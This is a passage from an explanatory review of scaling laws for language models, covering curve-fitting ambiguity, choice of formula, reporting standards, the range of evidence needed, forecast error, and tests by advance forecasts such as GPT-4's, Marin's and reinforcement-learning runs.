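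The 14-fold to 146-fold spread could be an underestimate, because the search for extreme fits might have missed some. But part of it comes from poor optimization. The standard procedure's fitting losses were 2% to 180% above the minimum, which let more alternative fits qualify than a properly optimized fit would have. Using more starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 ladder, a grid of 32 points happened to find a better fit than the grid of 3,125. Nobody yet knows how much of the spread would remain with perfect optimization.

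The gaps are also much larger when measured in compute than in loss, because the curves are nearly flat at these scales. With Epoch AI's constants and a budget like Chinchilla's, lowering the loss by 0.01 takes about 1.4 times the compute, and lowering it by 0.06 takes about 15 times. A developer who only wants to predict the next model's loss could tolerate an error of 0.06, but the same error would be serious for someone estimating how much compute a given loss will require or how much compute a new method saves.

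Mlodozeniec and Frei propose replacing the grid of starting points with branch and bound, a search method that can prove how close an answer is to the best one. The method needs a fast way to rule out whole regions of constants. They get one by rewriting each power-law term as $K r^{s}$, where $K$ is the term's value at the smallest scale in the ladder, $r = e^{-\alpha}$, and $s$ is the logarithm of the ratio of a run's scale to that smallest scale. Increasing $E$, $K$ or $r$ then never lowers the prediction for any run in the ladder.

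The search begins with a range of values for each constant, together called a box. Setting every constant to the bottom of its range gives the lowest prediction for each run, and setting every constant to the top gives the highest. If a measured loss falls outside that interval, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Adding up these distances gives a minimum fitting loss for the box. The algorithm discards the box if that minimum is worse than the best fit found so far, and otherwise cuts it in half and checks each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. A similar search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among the nearly optimal fits.

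For three constants this is fast, taking under a minute for each edge of the forecast range. For five constants the algorithm can certify the best fit, but certifying the range of forecasts at a useful tolerance needed more compute than Mlodozeniec and Frei had, so they used an ordinary search on the four real ladders.

The guarantee also assumes that the formula is right. In the invented example, the certified range of losses at 300 times the largest compute runs from 0.12 to 0.24. The true loss there, calculated from the formula that generated the data, is about 0.045. Every nearly optimal fit is too high by a factor of more than 2.6, because fitting the three-constant law turns the change in slope into an approach to a floor, and the true curve has no floor. A range of forecasts therefore has to allow for other formulas as well as other constants.

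### Choosing between formulas

The constants or formula that best fit the ladder may not give the best predictions at larger scales. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) give an example in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. They trained an image classifier on a large dataset and measured its error on a second one, after showing it ten labelled images per class. They fitted a power law with a floor to results from up to 500 million training images. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40, each with its own floor and multiplier, gave almost indistinguishable curves over this range. An exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but 0.40 gave the best predictions at 1 to 2 billion images, only two to four times the maximum used in the fit.

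There are two likely reasons. When several curves fit almost equally well, random noise can determine which one ranks first. Early points can also mislead, because a model that has only just begun to do better than guessing may not have reached the power-law region. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues demonstrated the second problem with a simple classifier on artificial data in which 20% of the labels were wrong, so they knew the lowest achievable error exactly. The usual formula described the error accurately only after they dropped the smaller datasets.

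They propose a formula that can also describe the early part of the curve:

$$\frac{L - E}{(L_0 - L)^{k}} = A\,x^{-a}$$

Here $x$ is the amount of data and $L_0$ is the error from guessing. With $k = 0$ the formula is the usual power law with a floor. With $k > 0$ the curve starts near $L_0$, falls slowly at first and becomes a power law later. They fitted this formula and three older ones to the smaller scales and tested each on the larger ones. The table gives typical errors for six of their tasks. The third older formula is $L = A(1/x + g)^a$, which levels off when $x$ is much larger than $1/g$.

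| Task | Power law, no floor | Power law with floor | $A(1/x+g)^a$ | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 26% | 3.9% | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| Translation, 28 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 17% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Translation, 6 encoder and 28 decoder layers | 23% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Language model, 17 million parameters | 1.5% | 0.06% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
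| Language model, 134 million parameters | 1.6% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| Language model, 1.07 billion parameters | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.45% | 0.13% |

The translation and language-model errors are not comparable, because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues rescaled the language models' losses to lie between 0 and 1. In each row, the formula without a floor, which Kaplan and colleagues used, has by far the largest error.

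The choice among the other three is less clear. The new formula came first in more than 70% of 72 image tasks, but on language models it was often within the margin of error of the ordinary power law with a floor. This makes sense if those models were already in the power-law region, where the two formulas are nearly the same. The tests also reached only about twice the scale used for fitting. They are strong evidence for including a floor, but they don't show which formula to trust at 300 times the scale.

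The choice of formula also affects the exponent. For the language models, the power law with a floor and the new formula both gave exponents of about a third, while the other two formulas gave much smaller ones.

Laws with both $N$ and $D$ raise another question, which is whether the two interact. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues they don't: doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Kaplan and colleagues instead added the two penalties and raised the sum to a power, so extra data helps a small model less. Mlodozeniec and Frei list several papers from 2025 and 2026, among them *Skaling*, that combine the two ideas:

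$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, and setting $E = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ gives the one from Kaplan and colleagues. Researchers can therefore estimate the strength of the interaction instead of assuming it. Because the combined formula includes both originals, it can never fit the ladder worse than either, so a better fit is evidence for it only if the formula also predicts runs that were not used in the fit. Adding a sixth constant also increases the ambiguity that already exists with five.

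Fitting fewer constants at a time is often more stable, and Li and colleagues recommend splitting the problem where possible. The IsoFLOP method does this by finding the best model size for each budget and then fitting a power law to the results. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei cite work by Czech and colleagues (2026) showing that the parabolas researchers fit to each budget's losses can bias the result, especially if the tested sizes cover a wide range or are not centred on the best one. Czech and colleagues also offer a simpler way to fit the full formula. For any given values of the two exponents, ordinary least squares gives $E$, $A$ and $B$ directly, so only the exponents need a search. This works with squared errors on the raw losses but not with the Huber penalty on their logarithms, which Mlodozeniec and Frei say has extrapolated better in their experience.

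### What a paper has to report

Outsiders found the error in the Chinchilla constants only because a figure happened to contain the data. Most papers make this kind of check difficult. Li and colleagues counted how many of their 51 papers supplied the necessary information:

| Information | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
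| Definition of the variables | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| Losses or other scores, or the trained models | 17 |

Most papers that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50 per law, and most papers did not meaningfully test their law.

To test how much the missing details matter, Li and colleagues refitted three ladders, changing one choice at a time. They used the recovered Chinchilla data, the runs from Porian and colleagues, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. The optimizer's starting point made a large difference on two of the three, but on the runs from Porian and colleagues, nearly every way of choosing it gave the same answer. When they started the optimizer from the original Chinchilla constants, it returned almost the same constants, even though the full grid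 of starting points found a better fit to the same data. A researcher who starts from a published law can therefore seem to confirm it just because the optimizer hardly moved.

The choice of penalty mattered less than most other choices, but changing it still produced a wide range of recommended model sizes. The mix of runs mattered more. For budgets above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the recommended ratio was below 18 tokens per parameter when the fit used only runs below 18, and above 22 when it used only runs above 22.

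One of their findings seems to conflict with the evidence for careful tuning. They got more stable fits with a fixed learning rate than by picking the best of several for each run. They suspect that none of the rates they tried was quite right, so each model missed its optimum by a different amount. Lourie and colleagues' analysis suggests the same problem, because errors that differ between the small and large ends of a ladder change the slope of the fitted curve. If so, thorough tuning would still help, but a rough search could be worse than a fixed learning rate.

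These refits measure how sensitive the results are to the choices made, but not which choices are correct. Li and colleagues judged their laws mainly by comparing them with those of Kaplan and Hoffmann, and did not train a larger model to test them. They also report that the formula from Kaplan and colleagues always gave an optimal dataset of a single token. This may be due to a mistake in their printed equation, which has $N$ and $D$ in the numerators, while the original has them in the denominators.

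They propose a checklist for future papers, which covers four stages:

- **The formula:** its exact form, the constants to fit and any assumptions about how the variables interact.
- **The training runs:** the number of models, their sizes and token counts, the data and any repetition in it, the method of counting parameters and compute, and how settings such as the learning rate change with scale.
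- **The losses:** the test data, the saved copies of each model that went into the fit, and any smoothing or interpolation.
- **The fit:** the penalty, the optimizer and its settings, the starting points, any runs left out, and how the researchers tested the result.

The list includes whether a paper releases its models and code, but the Chinchilla case suggests that two items that are easier to provide matter most, a table of the loss from every run and constants printed to enough decimal places to reproduce the curve. Anyone with the table can repeat the fit with a better optimizer or a different formula. Hoffmann and colleagues named their optimizer, penalty and starting grid, but that description would not have been enough to find the error.

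## How many orders of magnitude of evidence are enough

As a common rule of thumb, a claimed power law should look roughly straight on log-log axes over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. There should also be a mechanism that explains why the quantity follows a power law. The relation between body size and metabolic rate meets both criteria, because it holds from bacteria to whales and has a theory behind it. Scaling laws for language models often span two orders of magnitude on the horizontal axis but fall far short of that on the vertical one, and researchers have not agreed on a mechanism.

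### What a straight line proves

A straight line on a log-log plot is weaker evidence of a power law than it seems. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 random numbers from each of three distributions: a power law, a log-normal and an exponential. They plotted the share of numbers above each value on log-log axes, and all three plots looked roughly straight. They conclude that straightness is a necessary but not sufficient condition for a power law.

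One way to test for a power law is to fit one to the data, generate many artificial datasets from the fit, and measure how far each dataset strays from a perfect power law. The test rejects the power law if a tenth or fewer of the artificial datasets stray at least as far as the real one. If the power law passes, the next step is to compare it with alternatives such as the log-normal.

These tests are for probability distributions, such as how often earthquakes of each size occur. They don't carry over directly to scaling laws, because a scaling law relates two quantities, one of which the researcher sets. But researchers can apply the same logic by simulating ladders of training runs from a fitted law, adding the scatter they see between repeated runs, and checking whether the real losses fall further from the curve than the simulated ones.

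Few papers go that far, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) cites the warning from Clauset and colleagues and compares its power laws with exponential curves of the form $a + b e^{-cx}$. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for loss against data, and 5 to 100 times smaller for loss against parameters, with one exception. The exponential is a weak alternative, though, because it goes from 10% to 90% of its total fall while $x$ grows only 22-fold, so it can't follow a loss that keeps falling over several orders of magnitude. A power law with a different floor, or one whose slope changes partway, would be a harder test. These alternatives can also fit a ladder of training runs about equally well and still give very different forecasts.

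### Why loss fails the rule

With an exponent of 0.05, reducing loss a hundredfold takes $100^{1/0.05} = 10^{40}$ times the compute. The eight orders of magnitude of compute in the study by Kaplan and colleagues would reduce it only 2.5-fold.

If the loss has a floor, the full loss can't fall a hundredfold: a loss of 3 can't drop to 0.03 when the floor is about 1.8. The rule could instead apply to the loss above the floor, which falls proportionally faster. The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published for Chinchilla imply a compute exponent of about 0.155, so a hundredfold fall would take about 13 orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI's refitted exponents give about 11. With the published exponents, a series of training runs that began at the smallest fixed compute budget in the Chinchilla study would have to end at roughly a hundred million times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

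The vertical requirement could arguably be dropped altogether. It suits data that nobody controls, where the few largest events decide whether the tail of the plot is straight. Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations in the tail just to locate reliably where the power law begins. In a training ladder, researchers choose the scales, can repeat any run, and average each loss over a large amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing. They estimated that the loss varied between random seeds by less than 1% of its typical value, so a threefold fall is more than a hundred times the noise. Laws with small vertical ranges can also extrapolate well, as in *Predict before you train* (2026), where a law for particle-physics models was accurate to within 1% at up to 113 times the largest compute used to fit it.

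The case for the rule is that many different curves look straight over a short range. Physicists had this argument about fractals, structures whose detail repeats at ever finer scales, which researchers identify by a straight line on a log-log plot. *Scaling Range and Cutoffs in Empirical Fractals* surveyed all the experimental papers on fractals in six Physical Review journals during the 1990s and found that the lines typically covered only 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude. *The Limited Scaling Range of Empirical Fractals* reports that the distribution is centred at 1.3 orders. Objects scattered at random, with no fractal structure, can produce lines of about that length. In *Apparent Fractality Emerging from Models of Random Distributions*, the lines typically looked straight over one to two orders of magnitude, and the range depended on how good a fit the researcher demanded. *Randomness and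 Apparent Fractality* also found that a uniformly random system can look fractal over a limited range.

Scaling ladders usually have less noise than those measurements, and some cover far more range. But the loss changes so little that a curve with a floor and a curve without one can stay very close together over the whole ladder. Requiring the loss to span two full orders of magnitude is therefore unreasonable, but the concern behind it is sound. Whether the data can distinguish two formulas depends on how much their predictions differ within the measured range, compared with the scatter of the runs.

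A good mechanism could make up for some of the missing range by predicting where the power law should stop. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) analyzes a model in which the data contain many features and a network learns each feature the first time it appears. Suppose the feature of rank $r$ appears with frequency proportional to $r^{-\zeta}$, and not knowing it adds loss proportional to $r^{-\beta}$. After $D$ samples, the network has probably learned the features up to a rank of about $D^{1/\zeta}$. The remaining features together add a loss above the floor that falls as $D^{-(\beta-1)/\zeta}$.

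In this model, the power law lasts only as long as there are rarer features left to find. If the number of features is finite, the remaining loss eventually falls exponentially instead. The model explains why a power law could appear, but it doesn't determine how many features real text has, so we can't yet use it to judge how far to trust a particular line.

### A floor that a short ladder hides

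An invented example shows how much harm a short ladder can do. Suppose the true law is

$$L = 1.7 + 1.3\,C^{-0.15}$$

with compute $C$ measured relative to the smallest run. A researcher who doesn't know about the floor draws a plain power law through the losses at $C = 1$ and $C = 100$, which gives an exponent of 0.053.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | True loss | Power law without a floor |
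|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | 1.84 |
| 100,000 | 1.93 | 1.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.86 | 1.44 |

Within the measured range, the two curves never differ by more than 0.04. Beyond about 460 times the compute of the largest run, the forecast falls below the floor of 1.7. The error is more serious for someone planning a budget, because the plain power law predicts that reaching a loss of 2.0 takes about 2,100 units of compute, when it actually takes about 17,600.

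The usual measures of fit do little to reveal the problem. If the researcher instead trains nine runs, evenly spaced on the log scale from 1 to 100, and fits the line by least squares, it explains 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss. With perfect measurements, no run lies more than 0.024 from the line. That is about as large as the variation between random seeds, so with real noise the line would usually pass a test of fit.

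Spreading the nine runs over four orders of magnitude, from 1 to 10,000, lets the researcher see that the formula is wrong before using it. The line still explains 98% of the variation, but some losses are now almost 0.09 away from it. They also follow a pattern, with losses above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. The wider range doesn't make the wrong formula safe to extrapolate. At a thousand times the largest run, the forecast is still 0.34 too low.

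Adding a floor to the formula fixes the bias, but a ladder spanning two orders of magnitude is too short to locate the floor. If we subtract 1.5 or 1.9 from the losses instead of the true floor of 1.7, the result is still nearly straight on log-log axes. Curves with these two floors, drawn through the same two end points, stay within 0.02 of the true loss over the whole ladder, but at $C = 100{,}000$ they predict 1.86 and 2.02, while the true loss is 1.93. This is also a problem for the two-orders rule, because researchers usually choose the floor that makes the loss above it follow a power law best, so the plot is straight partly because of that choice.

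### How forecast error grows with distance

For a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares, there is an exact formula for the uncertainty that comes from noise. Let $x$ be the logarithm of compute and $s$ the scatter of the runs around the line, measured in the logarithm of the loss. For $n$ runs at $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$, the standard error of the fitted line at a target $x_*$ is

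$$\mathrm{SE}(x_*) = s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_* - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

The first term under the root is the uncertainty in the height of the line, and the second is the uncertainty in its slope. An error in the slope changes the prediction more the farther the target is from the middle of the ladder. The denominator of the second term measures how widely the runs are spread, so a wider range makes that term smaller.

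Suppose a line is fitted to nine runs, evenly spaced on a log scale, and extended to a target three orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. If the runs cover two orders of magnitude, the target is 4 orders from their middle, and the squared distances of the runs from the middle sum to 3.75. The standard error of the line at the target is then $s\sqrt{1/9 + 16/3.75}$, or 2.1 times the scatter $s$. If the runs cover four orders, the target is 5 orders from the middle but the sum is 15, so the standard error falls to 1.3 times the scatter. For predicting an individual new run, which has scatter of its own, these figures rise to 2.3 and 1.7.

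These multiples are small. With scatter of 0.8%, roughly equivalent to seed variation of 0.02, the two-order ladder has a standard error of 1.7% at the target, or about 0.03 in loss. The plain power law in the invented example misses by 0.30 at the same distance, so choosing the wrong formula causes about ten times as much error as the noise. The standard error doesn't include this larger error because its calculation assumes that the true relation is a straight line.

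Zhao and Ren point out that estimating a floor adds uncertainty that is correlated with uncertainty in the slope. For the invented curve, a small-error approximation gives a forecast standard error of 6.3 times the scatter (now measured in the loss itself) on the two-order ladder and 2.2 times on the four-order ladder. With scatter of 0.02, the standard errors are 0.13 and 0.04. The correct formula, which includes the floor, therefore gives a much less certain forecast than the plain power law appears to, and it benefits more from a longer ladder. On the two-order ladder, though, the standard error of 0.13 is still less than half the error from leaving out the floor.

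The range can grow in either direction. With nine evenly spaced runs and the target kept at $C = 100{,}000$, extending the two-order ladder upwards by two orders cuts the standard error from 2.1 to 0.8 times the scatter. Extending it downwards by two orders only cuts it to 1.3, but takes hardly any extra compute. However, the smallest models may not follow the same power law, and adding them only helps if they do and are well tuned. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports poor extrapolation from runs whose error is still near its starting level. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are also the hardest to tune, and the estimates of the floor from their small ladder were unstable.

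Adding runs within the same range improves precision more slowly than widening the range. A two-order ladder would need about 26 evenly spaced runs to match the standard error of 1.3 times the scatter that nine runs achieve over four orders. Moving runs towards the ends of the range helps more than adding them. With the nine runs split between the smallest and largest scales, the standard error on the two-order ladder drops from 2.1 to about 1.4 times the scatter. This supports the view of Lourie and colleagues that a few well-separated scales should be far more informative than many close together. In their comparison of normalization methods, they fitted laws at only two model sizes, 4 and 34 million parameters, and checked them at 134 million. But a researcher with runs only at the two ends can't tell whether the trend bends between them, so checking a held-out size, as they did, becomes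 essential.

Copies of a model saved partway through training can also provide more points. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that including them greatly improved the fit. Li and colleagues found that they only sometimes made the fit more stable. Copies from one run share the same settings and random seed, so they are not independent. Counting each as a separate run in the formula would make the forecast look more certain than it is.

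Small errors matter most when the forecast is about which of two methods will perform better. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) fitted a power law with a floor to each of two kinds of model, using a few runs of up to 40 exaFLOP ($4 \times 10^{19}$ operations). The fitted curves crossed between 4,000 and 5,000 exaFLOP. The real curves crossed between 200 and 300 exaFLOP, which is less than a tenth of the predicted compute and less than one order of magnitude beyond the largest run in the fit. The extrapolations captured the overall trend, but when two curves are nearly parallel, a slight error in either one moves the crossing point a long way.

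### Ranges in published studies

The table lists the ranges that some of the main studies covered. The loss figures for Kaplan and colleagues follow from their fitted exponents, and those for Hoffmann and colleagues come from Epoch AI's refitted constants.

| Study | Variable | Range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion | 6.3 |
| | Tokens | 22 million to 23 billion | 3.0 |
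| | Compute | 100-million-fold | 8 |
| | Loss | 1.9-fold to 3-fold fall | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | Compute | $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP | 2.7 |
| | Loss | 3.03 to 2.22 | 0.1 |
| | Loss above the floor | 1.21 to 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Porian and colleagues | Parameters | 5 million to 901 million | 2.3 |
| | Tokens | 5 million to 14 billion | 3.4 |
| Li and colleagues, own models | Parameters | 12 million to 1 billion | 1.9 |
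| Lourie and colleagues, fitted runs | Parameters | 4 million to 34 million | 0.9 |
| | Tokens | 50 million to 1.1 billion | 1.3 |
| | Compute | 170-fold | 2.2 |

All three compute ranges meet the two-orders rule, but none of the loss ranges comes close. Adding compute doesn't widen the loss range much. Kaplan and colleagues covered five more orders of magnitude of compute than Hoffmann and colleagues did with their fixed budgets, yet the loss in the Kaplan study fell by only a factor of two or three. A wide range in one variable also doesn't guarantee a wide range in the others. The Kaplan study's data law covers a much narrower range than its compute law.

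Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found no consensus on how wide a range of compute a ladder should cover, or on how many orders of magnitude beyond it a law stays accurate. The largest model in each paper ranged from 10 million to about 7 billion parameters, and only 13 papers trained any model above 2 billion. Fractal researchers, by contrast, had a convention. *Apparent Fractality Emerging from Models of Random Distributions* gives one order of magnitude as the smallest range they considered meaningful, but random arrangements also looked fractal over a range that wide.

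A single threshold for scaling laws would probably be misleading too. Two orders of magnitude of compute may be plenty for choosing between designs at three times the compute of the largest run, but far too little for estimating a floor or forecasting results after a thousandfold increase. The range needed also depends on the noise and on how sure the researcher is of the formula.

A more useful check is to remove the largest models from the ladder and see whether the forecast changes. Researchers can do this with any ladder without training new models. When Li and colleagues kept only their models of up to about 100 million parameters, the recommended number of tokens per parameter shifted a great deal. If removing the top order of magnitude changes a forecast substantially, there is little reason to expect the forecast to hold when another order of magnitude is added.

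## Testing a scaling law by predicting larger training runs

A researcher can test a scaling law by fitting it to the smaller models in a series and predicting the losses of the largest ones. This takes little extra compute, but the researcher has already seen those losses. Predicting the loss of a run that hasn't happened yet is a harder test. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for the law if the forecaster had little freedom to adjust it and if it extrapolated far beyond the fitted runs.

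### Ranking the tests

From weakest to strongest, the common tests are:

1. **Fit to the same data.** Researchers check how closely the curve passes to the runs they fitted it to. This can expose a bad formula, but a wrong formula often passes, like the line without a floor in the previous section's invented example.
2. **Largest runs held out afterwards.** Researchers fit the curve to the smaller runs and predict the larger ones, whose losses they already know. They can still try several formulas or drop awkward runs until the prediction works, perhaps without noticing that they are doing it.
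3. **Forecast fixed before the run.** Nobody knows the answer yet, so nobody can tune the curve to match it. Outsiders have to take the developer's word for when it made the forecast and whether it made others.
4. **Forecast published before the run.** Anyone can check the date and the number, and the developer can't quietly drop a forecast that fails.

Cross-validation is only a slightly stronger test of a scaling law than checking how well the curve fits. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* uses tenfold cross-validation, which splits the runs into ten groups and predicts each group from a curve fitted to the other nine. This mainly tests interpolation, because most of the left-out runs fall between smaller and larger runs used in the fit. The thesis therefore tests extrapolation separately.

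The extrapolation ratio measures how far a forecast extends beyond the runs used to fit the scaling law. It is the compute of the predicted run divided by the compute of the largest fitted run. A published forecast with a ratio of 2 can be weaker evidence for the law than a held-out test with a ratio of 300.

### GPT-4

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of smaller models with the same method as GPT-4, fitted a power law with a floor to their losses, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training set. GPT-4 used at least 10,000 times as much compute as any of the smaller models. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results. The report describes the accuracy as high and shows the predicted and actual losses on a plot.

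*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes that plot as covering about ten orders of magnitude of compute. If so, the smaller models span about six and the forecast covers the other four. Six orders of magnitude is a much wider range than most ladders cover, which should reduce the error in the fitted slope.

OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. Over a set of problems $P$, OpenAI found roughly

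$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log \text{pass rate}(C)] = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over the set and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The logarithm makes small improvements visible. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100 has improved a lot on this measure, although its ordinary score has barely moved.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

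The method works only if every model in the fit solves every problem at least once, given enough attempts. So it can't forecast success on problems the small models never solve, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware, dataset and training method, citing competition and safety. Its plots show compute only relative to GPT-4's. An outsider could read approximate losses off the plot and refit the curve, as Epoch AI did for Chinchilla, but couldn't check whether OpenAI left out any runs or made other forecasts that failed, so the evidence depends on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in the report that it hopes registering predictions before large training runs will become a common goal in the field.

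### Chinchilla against Gopher

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, but this comparison tested a choice of model size rather than a predicted loss. Chinchilla used about 200 times as much compute as the largest fixed budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, so the test was at a scale that developers cared about.

Many other allocation rules would also have passed this test. Under Epoch AI's refitted constants, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 0.03 lower than Gopher's. A model twice Chinchilla's size, trained on half as many tokens, should have a loss just 0.004 higher than Chinchilla's, so it would probably have beaten Gopher too.

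### Forecasts made in public

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has made some of the clearest advance forecasts. *About Delphi* describes a set of models that Marin trained with one recipe at compute budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP. The recipe lowers the learning rate by a set rule as the number of training tokens grows, so the largest model does not need separate tuning. That model had 25 billion parameters and trained on about 628 billion tokens. The team registered a forecast of its final loss, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. The forecast extrapolated compute by a factor of 300, so the largest run used in the fit took about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, and the fitted runs covered only about two orders of magnitude.

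Percentage errors in loss can be misleading, because most of the loss is a floor that scaling cannot remove. Epoch AI's constants allow a rough comparison, although they come from different data and a different vocabulary. With these constants, the predicted loss of a compute-optimal model is 2.41 for a compute budget 1/300 the size of Delphi's largest and 2.03 for the full budget. A forecast of no improvement would therefore be 19% too high. An error of 0.2% is about 1% of the expected fall in loss, equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 11%. By this standard, the Delphi forecast was very good.

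Marin's accurate forecast doesn't show that its runs were enough to determine the curve. On four ladders, including Delphi, Mlodozeniec and Frei found that curves that fitted equally well gave widely different predictions at 300 times the largest run. The curve Marin chose was accurate at the point it tested, but another with nearly the same fit could have missed. Testing more forecasts made with the same fitting method would help to show whether its accuracy was luck.

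A second forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 16 billion of 129 billion. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252, registered about a month earlier. According to the repost of that announcement, the run's loss was lower than forecast. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1% of the forecast, so the final loss was probably between 2.23 and 2.25.

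A forecast is still wrong if the model does better than predicted. By the same measure, a loss 1% lower than predicted is equivalent to using about 1.75 times the compute.

Marin's next model had 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and was to be trained on 18 trillion tokens. That training takes about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ formula with active parameters, or 25 times the compute of the two runs above. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena, which hosts Marin, announced a public prediction for the finished model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on text from many sources.

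The prediction was public by 2 September 2026, about two weeks into a run planned to last about three months. Early training losses were already available, but *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* found that a model's final loss generally becomes predictable from its own training curve about a third of the way through.

Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that pretraining finished on 5 November, several weeks earlier than planned. During the run, the training data changed twice, and the length of text the model processes at once rose from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. A change of data can immediately raise or lower the training loss, so it is better to compare the forecast with the result on a fixed benchmark such as Paloma. Even then, the comparison is a clean test of the scaling law only if the forecast allowed for those changes in advance.

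### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of correct answers. It can't exceed 1, so a curve for it needs an upper limit, just as a curve for loss has a lower limit.

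Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. When $C$ is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the remaining gap $A - R$ shrinks roughly as $C^{-B}$, so the curve differs from a power law approaching a ceiling mainly at the start of training. Khatri and colleagues chose this curve because it gave more stable fits than a power law.

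In the main experiments, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they measured its average pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, using 16 answers per problem. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fit because including them made the fit less stable. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" first compared design choices in short runs, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. For its largest test, it fitted a curve relating performance to compute using the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. It also tested the method on Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolating to 45,000. In both runs, the later measurements closely followed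 the predicted curve.

Khatri and colleagues predicted the rest of a run from its beginning, whereas OpenAI and Marin used separate small models to forecast the pretraining results of large ones. Nobody could have predicted Scout's performance from the 8-billion-parameter model's curve. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance using one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues leave laws that include model size to future work.

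A doubling of compute can also be an easy test. With $B = 2$, close to ScaleRL's value in one comparison, the model reaches 80% of its total gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. If the fit ended at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$, the next doubling would add only about 4% of the total gain. With ScaleRL's reported ceiling of 0.61, that is less than 0.03 in pass rate. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so a flat line might predict the result nearly as well as the fitted curve. The same doubling would be a much harder test if the fit ended before $C_{\text{mid}}$.

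Their forecasts of which setup would perform best are more informative. Increasing the answer limit from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the fitted curve's ceiling. The curves correctly predicted that the run with longer answers would end up ahead, even though the early ranking favored the other setup.

The results apply only to training recipes that stay stable. Khatri and colleagues limited their first comparisons to about 4,000 GPU-hours because some designs became unstable beyond that, and it may not be possible to predict this instability from a curve fitted to the early part of a run. They also found that runs with small batches stopped improving on separate benchmarks even while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising, so an accurate forecast of the pass rate would have been misleading about benchmark performance.

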